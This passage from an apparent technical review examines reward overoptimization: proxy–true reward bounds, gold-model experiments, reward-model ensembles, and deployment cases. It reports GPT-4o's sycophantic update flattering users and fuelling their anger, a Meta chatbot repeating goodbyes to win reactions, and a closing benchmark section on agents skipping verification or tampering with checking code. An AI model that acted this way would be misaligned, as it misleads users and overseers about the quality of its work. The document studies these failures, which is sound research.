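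MF-MES, the search rule that gathers information about the best value, fits one joint model to coarse and fine simulations, so a fine simulation of one wing also changes how much weight it gives the coarse simulation of similar wings. Preference tuning has no equivalent model of how AI and human labels relate, but a human label should have the same effect. If a person overrules the AI judge on a long answer, the judge may well be wrong about other long answers, and once that bias is clear, further checks of it are less useful. D-optimal design captures this kind of overlap between human labels but doesn't use the AI labels. WAPA uses both, but it fixes its predictions before the first human label arrives. HyPER predicts the value of a whole mix of human and AI labels without modelling either source's errors.

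A developer could try to fill the gap with a difference model, which learns how human rewards differ from the judge's, and pick the comparisons that are most informative about that difference. That would work only if the model's uncertainty were calibrated. MF-MES used most of its budget on a useless source when its joint model was wrong, and a difference model that overestimates the judge's accuracy would leave the same confident errors unchecked. CoAct and WAPA also pick only the top-ranked comparisons, so the others have no chance of being checked and reweighting can't recover the errors among them. Whichever rule picks the comparisons, part of the human budget should go to a random sample, which can reveal errors the rule would miss.

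## Why a correlation measured before training can fail during it

Human labels on a random sample can reveal a proxy reward's errors only on the kinds of answers in the sample, which before training come from the reference policy. A proxy that correlates strongly with human judgment on those answers can still be unsafe to train on. The risk depends on the proxy's errors among the answers it scores highest.

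### The selection argument

The argument has three premises. The first is that a correlation is an average over the reference policy's answers. Let $z_g$ and $z_r$ be an answer's proxy reward and true reward, each standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. For a single prompt,

$$\rho = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, z_g(x,y)\, z_r(x,y)$$

so an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times has a weight of one in a million.

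The second premise is that optimization changes these weights according to the proxy reward. Best-of-$n$ selection multiplies an answer's weight by $nu^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of answers that score lower. At $n=100$, the very top answers become 100 times more common, while an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 340 times rarer. Tuning with a KL penalty multiplies the weight by $e^{g/\beta}$, up to a constant. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and each rule multiplies its weight by the same factor in either case.

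The third premise is that the proxy's errors among high-scoring answers differ from its errors on average. If they do, the average error measured before training no longer applies to the answers the new policy gives.

The first two premises are true by definition, so the argument's force depends on the third. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula that shows which errors matter. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of the answers at score quantile $u$. The average true reward of the best-of-$n$ winner is then

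$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

At $n=64$, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. The correlation depends on the whole curve $Q$, so two proxies can have the same correlation but very different average true rewards among their top scores. Gui and colleagues also prove that changing $Q$ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores changes $V_n$ by at most $n\delta$ times the range of the true reward. A flaw in the top thousandth therefore has little effect at $n=10$ but can have a large one at $n=1{,}000$.

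### Normal scores

Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and both are measured in standard deviations from their means. An answer with a proxy score of $z_g$ then has an average true reward of $\rho z_g$, whether the score is ordinary or extreme. The highest proxy score among 1,000 answers is 3.24 on average. The average true reward of that answer is 3.02 if the correlation is 0.93, and 1.62 if it is 0.5.

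In this case the correlation only scales down the gain in true reward. The proxy overstates the winner's quality, but a larger $n$ always helps. Tuning with a KL penalty behaves the same way, raising the standardized proxy reward by $1/\beta$ and the true reward by $\rho/\beta$. A developer who expects a good correlation to persist through training is in effect assuming something like joint normality.

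That assumption is stronger than it looks, because bell-shaped scores are not enough. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems where each answer is right or wrong, and let the scores of both groups be normal. Right answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest-scoring right one, at roughly

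$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, they overtake right answers near $n=3{,}000$. If it is 1.5, they do so near $n=7$. As $n$ grows, which group wins depends less on the means and more on the spreads. The formula is a rough approximation, especially for small $n$, and does not give the best $n$ exactly.

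### Heavy-tailed errors

A random error $\varepsilon$ is heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, or formally if $e^{tx}P(\varepsilon > x)\to\infty$ for every $t>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, let the proxy reward be the true reward plus an independent error, $g = r+\varepsilon$. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the true reward has a much lighter tail, then

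$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid g \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[r]$$

If the error's tail shrinks too slowly, the answers with the most extreme scores are no better on average than answers picked at random. If the tail shrinks fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as the score rises.

The difference lies in the most likely explanation of a very high score. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. If $f$ is the density of the error, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is good are $f(s-1)/f(s)$. For normal errors with variance 3, the odds are

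$$e^{(2s-1)/6}$$

which grow without limit, because a good answer needs a slightly smaller error to reach $s$ and that difference matters more and more. For errors from Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has variance 3, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{3+s^2}{3+(s-1)^2}\right)^2$$

The odds peak at about 3 to 1 near $s=2.3$ and then fall back towards even. An error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so a score of 20 provides almost no information about the answer.

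Both proxies have a correlation of 0.28 with the true reward. The table shows how often best-of-$n$ selection returns a good answer.

| $n$ | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 72% |
| 100 | 82% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 52% |

At $n=10$ the heavy-tailed proxy is as good as the other, so a developer who tested only small values of $n$ would have no reason to prefer either. Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, fall between the two. If they had the same variance, the share of good answers would level off at 69%.

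A KL penalty does not reliably help here. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, if scores follow the same $t$ distribution, about one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Giving such answers 0.2% of the time raises the average score by about 3, with a KL divergence of only 0.03. With normal scores of the same variance, the same increase requires a divergence of at least 1.5. The theorem does not show that training finds such policies.

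There is little evidence that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result when one model scored random strings of tokens. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from Starling 7B, the larger model. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, for a KL divergence of about 13. Two models and one search method are too few to settle whether other reward models have heavy-tailed errors. But an AI judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 cannot have them, and a developer can cap the scores of any other proxy.

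Capping the scores would not remove errors that depend on how good the answer is. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is why policies get worse in practice even when reward models look light-tailed.

### A rare flaw

Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets a proxy reward of +6 but has a true reward of −6, perhaps because it is confident and well organized but relies on invented sources. For all other answers, the two rewards are equal and follow a standard normal distribution. The error is at most 12, so it has no heavy tail, but it occurs only on the worst answers.

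The correlation is still high, at 0.93, because each reward has a variance of about $0.999 + 0.001\times 36 \approx 1.035$ and their covariance is about $0.999 - 0.001\times 36 = 0.963$. In best-of-$n$ selection, a flawed answer almost always wins if the candidates include one, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. The last column shows the jointly normal case with the same correlation.

| $n$ | A flawed answer wins | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | True reward if jointly normal |
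|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 18% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 39% | 4.2 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −2.6 | 3.0 |

The proxy reward rises throughout the table. The true reward peaks near $n=50$, and past about $n=400$ the selected answers are worse than random ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once, as it does here.

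A pilot sample would probably not reveal the problem. If humans label 500 random answers, the chance that none is flawed is $0.999^{500}$, or 61%. In that case, the proxy and the true reward agree on every answer in the sample, so the developer measures a correlation of 1.

The flaw does even more damage when the developer tunes the policy with a KL penalty. At $\beta=1$, the best policy for the proxy reward gives flawed answers 20% of the time and has an average true reward of −0.4, at a KL divergence of 1.3. Best-of-10 has a slightly larger divergence, 1.4, but an average true reward of 1.5. The KL-penalized policy weights answers exponentially by their proxy reward, so it matters how high the flawed answers score, while best-of-$n$ uses only their rank. The KL divergence does not show whether the policy has moved towards good answers or flawed ones.

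El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these two kinds of failure the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. Pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal in the weak form, as with the heavy-tailed errors above, and harmful in the strong form, as with the rare flaw. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and finds that the outcome also depends on how the two are related. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, and maximizing the measure minimizes the goal.

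Reinforcement learning can stall near a bad answer even when the proxy scores the best answer higher and maximizing the proxy would eventually lead away from the bad one. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), this can happen when the policy already gives the bad answer more often than the best one and the proxy scores the bad answer above the policy's average.

Real proxies sometimes fail among the answers they score highest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers had a higher share of correct answers than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one of them, the answer Nemotron-340B picked out of 32 was correct 7.6 percentage points less often than a random answer.

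In the same tests, a reward model's average accuracy at ranking answers predicted where limiting $n$ would help almost as well as a measure of the top scores did. Low accuracy is therefore a useful warning, but high accuracy is weaker evidence of safety, because a pool of 32 answers per prompt doesn't test selection from 1,000, where much rarer flaws start to matter.

### What a correlation guarantees

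*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this failure. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which here is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and requiring a lower true reward excludes training that merely yields little or no gain. By this definition, best-of-1,000 selection is reward hacking in the rare-flaw case but not in the heavy-tailed example, where the gain shrinks towards zero without becoming a loss.

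They also derive a lower bound on the true improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, let $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared change,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

Now take the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not explain, $d = z_g - \rho z_r$. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance $1+\rho^2-2\rho^2 = 1-\rho^2$. Because its mean there is zero, its average under the new policy is

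$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)\,d\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[d^2\big]} = \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. Since $\mathbb{E}_\pi[d] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[z_g]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_r]$, rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_r] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_g] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

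The left side is the true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The bound subtracts a penalty from the proxy's improvement, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference or the correlation falls. The bound requires that the new policy never give an answer that the reference policy could not have given, because the correlation carries no information about such answers.

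In the rare-flaw case, best-of-1,000 selection raises the proxy reward by 4.9 standard deviations, and the chi-squared divergence is about 466. The penalty is $\sqrt{0.134\times 466}\approx 7.9$, so the bound is $(4.9-7.9)/0.93 \approx -3.2$. This allows a loss of up to 3.2 standard deviations. The actual loss is 2.6, so the bound is correct but does not guarantee an improvement. With weaker selection, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.85 at $n=10$ and 0.23 at $n=100$, but it is negative by $n=200$.

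The policy can improve even when the bound is negative. If the rewards were jointly normal with the same correlation, the bound at $n=1{,}000$ would be even lower, about −5.3, but the true reward would have risen by 3.0. The bound has to hold for every true reward with that correlation, so it can't be used to tell a harmless proxy from a dangerous one.

No other formula based on the same numbers would give a guarantee for longer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation, which leads to a tighter bound,

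$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_r] \;\ge\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_g] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[z_g]^2}$$

Setting it to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_g]^2 = (1-\rho^2)\chi^2$, which is also where the first bound reaches zero. Past that point, the new policy is worse than the old one under at least one possible true reward that has the measured correlation.

Realistic proxies reach that point early. When all scores differ, best-of-$n$ selection has a chi-squared divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$, so the penalty grows with the square root of $n$. The average highest score among $n$ normally distributed scores grows only with the square root of $\log n$. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee ends at $n=5$. A judge with 75% agreement has this correlation on balanced comparisons, though the correlation between scores for single answers may be different.

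The problem remains when the proxy's average error is measured another way. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the mean squared error over the reference policy's answers and proves that good results also depend on coverage. In the rare-flaw case, that error is only $0.001\times 12^2 = 0.144$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against this measure because doubling every proxy reward changes the squared error but not which answer wins. Using an error measure that ignores scale, it finds that best-of-$n$ selection is optimal, although reward hacking can still occur when $n$ is large.

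The worst-case limit $\zeta$ in MF-GP-UCB applies to the gap between proxy and true reward for every answer, so no amount of optimization can invalidate it. But rare gross errors again make it too loose to be useful. In the rare-flaw case, $\zeta$ is 12, so an answer with a proxy reward of −3 could have a true reward of +9. Laidlaw and colleagues rejected a uniform limit for their definition because, in many realistic cases, the gap is arbitrarily large in some situations.

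### Why engineers can live with this

This problem also arises outside language models. An optimizer that works on a coarse simulation will find designs that perform better in the simulation than in reality, such as wings whose drag comes mainly from small eddies that a coarse grid misses.

Engineers have this problem too, but they usually check the final design with the accurate source. Kandasamy and colleagues build this check into their measure of success. In their analysis, a search has infinite regret until it queries the accurate source, and after that only designs evaluated with that source count. If a coarse simulation leads a designer to a bad wing, a single run of the accurate simulation reveals the mistake, and the designer loses only the resources spent on the search.

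A developer who needs only one good answer can have a person check it. If best-of-1,000 selection picks a flawed press release, a careful reader can reject it and look at the next candidate. But a policy writes a new answer to every prompt, and checking a million answers a day at a dollar per human label would cost a million dollars a day.

Labelling more of the reference policy's answers in advance isn't a practical substitute. A 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed answer takes about 3,000 random labels if the flaw affects one answer in 1,000, and about three million if it affects one in a million. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concludes more generally that, under the paper's conditions, specifying a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent that pursues outcomes takes a prohibitive amount of information, while random or simple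 behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also gives better results than either extreme, much as $n=50$ does in the rare-flaw table. The paper's model differs greatly from a chatbot that answers one question at a time, so it supports the point only by analogy.

Labels on the new policy's answers are much more informative. Once best-of-1,000 selection returns flawed answers 63% of the time, labeling five random answers will turn up at least one flawed answer more than 99% of the time. Such a sample can't show that every answer is sound, and it may miss a flaw that appears only on unusual prompts. But it does show whether the policy has got worse on average, which the 500 labels from before training could not.

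## What happened when policies were trained on cheap rewards

To find the point where a policy stops improving, researchers need accurate judgments of its answers at many stages of training. Collecting that many human labels would be expensive, so most experiments on overoptimization use a large reward model in place of people. Two companies have also reported the results of training deployed chatbots on user feedback.

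### Gold reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

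The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed one curve for best-of-$n$ selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. The first sets the early gain and the second sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ and reinforcement learning at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, best-of-$n$ would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to $n=60{,}000$. (The other formula can't hold near the start, where its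 slope is infinite.)

The fall in gold reward rules out jointly normal errors, because with those, stronger selection would always help. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same labels did not work as well as having four times as many. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

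Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method will not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at any given divergence. It only kept the policy from moving as far, much as stopping early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The synthetic design makes it affordable to measure the whole curve, but it uses a gold model in place of human judgment. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so the proxies may have matched it more closely than they would have matched people. The gold model's labels also had no noise. If the gold model scored confident nonsense too highly, a policy that learned to write it would have counted as improved.

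### How far more labels go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

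$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from the labels by only 37%. The KL divergence that the labels can support grows with the logarithm of their number, so doubling the labels justifies only about 0.7 more.

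To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward it could produce. With noiseless labels, the gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt M$ clearly did not fit.

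These tests only selected or reweighted answers from the reference policy, so they don't show what happens when a policy learns to write answers that the reference policy almost never gave. The bound also assumes that the developer picks the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. Labels collected later, on the tuned policy's own answers, could do better.

### Direct preference methods and AI judges

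DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL control. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

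Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL control, the models performed best after only a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

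This design is closer to practice because people supplied the training labels. The evaluator was still a model, GPT-4, which may have its own biases. But any bias it shared with the labels would tend to hide a decline, so the observed decline is probably real.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that among models of the same size, a tuned policy's accuracy at ranking answer pairs had no visible relationship to the quality of what it wrote. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reported a similar mismatch for AI judges. Judges with up to 14 billion parameters compared new stories from a policy throughout its DPO training. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings,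 the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. In a separate test, a policy trained with a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate did better than one trained with a later version of the judge that was 82.3% accurate. A developer who picks a judge by its accuracy on old answers may therefore pick the worse one for training.

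The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the seven-out-of-eight result suggests. The gold judge had learned from Reddit votes and answered directly, like the judges that came out ahead. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy opened with the same line. The gold judge rated that policy highly, but people reading several of its stories might not have.

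### Reward model ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

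$$\bar g - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(g_1,\dots,g_5)$$

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and in some tests a quarter of its labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a typical single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Selecting by the ensemble's lowest score or with the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization, while selecting by the plain average did when labels were noisy.

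In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with labels from people. At each model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out human preferences, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidates, their top-scoring candidates differed more than half the time.

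Ensembles of reward models that differed in pretraining performed better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Some failures remained even with ensembles. Policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. All the reward models in an ensemble scored these answers highly, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

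Suppose each model's score is the true reward plus an error $s$ that all the models share and an error $e_k$ of its own, with the errors independent. The average over $K$ models then has an error variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{K}$$

Averaging five reward models removes 80% of the variance from their independent errors but none of the error they share. Coste and colleagues' five models had the same pretraining and labels, so the disagreement penalty could penalize only errors that differed between training runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, finding that more judges add little information when their errors are correlated.

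A test with known answers avoids the need for a gold model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was how confident four language models from different developers were, on average, that a solution was right. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the models' average confidence kept rising.

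### Chi-squared and KL penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues derived the lower bound on true improvement from a proxy's correlation with the true reward. They also tested the penalty that follows from it, which uses the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. Both divergences are averages over the new policy's answers. An answer that has become 1,000 times more common counts as 6.9 in the KL divergence and 999 in the chi-squared divergence.

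The four settings were traffic with some self-driving cars, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and chatbot tuning. The first three had the same kinds of flawed proxy as the reward-repair experiments. In the chatbot setting, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the true reward.

In the first three settings, a policy makes many decisions in a row, so there are two ways to measure its distance from the reference policy. One compares the actions the two policies would take in the same situation, and the other also compares how often they reach each situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference each time stays close to it by the first measure, but the patient's glucose may drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two measures are the same.

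The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. For penalties on situations, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, situations | Chi-squared, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
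| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the reference policy. In the pandemic and insulin settings, penalties on actions brought no real improvement, while penalties on situations did. Whether the penalty applied to actions or situations mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic setting.

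The chatbot row matters most for preference tuning. There, chi-squared gained 0.57 over the reference policy and KL gained 0.44, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so five runs are weak evidence of a difference. Chi-squared was more consistent, and across the settings it tended to work over a wider range of strengths. That is useful because the strengths in the table were chosen using the true reward, which a developer can't do.

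Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit the larger reward model too, so they did not train a chatbot directly on it for comparison. A gold model is a reliable measure only of policies that were not optimized against it.

### User feedback as a reward

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* measured the effect of giving a cheap signal more weight in training. The signal was the "Love" reaction, which users give to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. The researchers first checked their reward model for these reactions on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when users tried that version. None of those versions had been tuned for Love reactions, so the check could not show how well the scores would predict reactions once a chatbot was trained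 to maximize them.

They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users received one of the three versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
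|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means about 1,280 reactions per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both tuned versions.

The chatbot became more cheerful and also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a Love reaction when they say goodbye, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye again and again when a user typed something unclear. The researchers saw no such repetition at the lower weight, but "bye" was still almost three times as common as before. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as they had before.

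Users got a version at random, so the change in training caused the extra reactions. But Love reactions were the training target, so their rise is not independent evidence of better answers. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, and the study doesn't report careful human judgments of the three versions, so the actual loss of quality could be larger or smaller than 16%.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

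The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same signal that the company had just added to training. A flattering model could be expected to do well in both the evaluations and the trial.

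This was a single deployment, and OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, and OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. But the case does show that an imperfect signal can cause problems even when training still uses a better one.

### Why a weighted sum does not correct bias

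Developers commonly combine reward signals by giving each one a weight and adding them up. Write each signal as the true reward plus a bias, $g_k = r + b_k$, and let the weights sum to 1. The total is

$$\sum_k w_k g_k = r + \sum_k w_k b_k$$

A weighted sum keeps each signal's bias in proportion to its weight, however many thumbs ratings the developer collects. Unlike the control variate estimate, it never compares a cheap signal with human labels of the same answers, so it doesn't subtract the bias. The biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions and the weights happen to balance them.

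A small change in the weights can upset that balance. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is flattering. The primary signal scores the flattering answer 1 point lower, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the flattering answer's lead is

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

The flattering answer has a lower total reward than the other answer when $w$ is below one third, and a higher one when $w$ is above it. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the best policy for the total reward gives the flattering answer 27% of the time at $w=0.3$ and 88% of the time at $w=0.4$. The primary signal is equally accurate at both weights, but at $w=0.4$ the other signal outweighs it.

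Meta's setup differed slightly because each reward had its own set of prompts, but the weights still determined how much each reward counted relative to the others. The researchers limited the damage by trying several weights and checking the results, so the correction came from people reading replies. They suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high. That would stop the chatbot from sacrificing helpfulness to get reactions, as far as the helpfulness model can detect it. To remove a bias instead of containing it, a developer has to estimate it from human labels, as the difference models do.

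### Reward hacking in current models

Recent benchmarks mostly test AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and can sometimes pass a test without doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that checks the result. Some models almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses this behaviour only when the model can solve the task honestly.

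More reinforcement learning was also associated with more hacking. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, and its close relative R1-Zero, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, did so substantially more often. In 72% of the hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut. This makes many episodes easier to find, usually by having an AI judge read the reasoning afterwards, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls the available detection methods underdeveloped.

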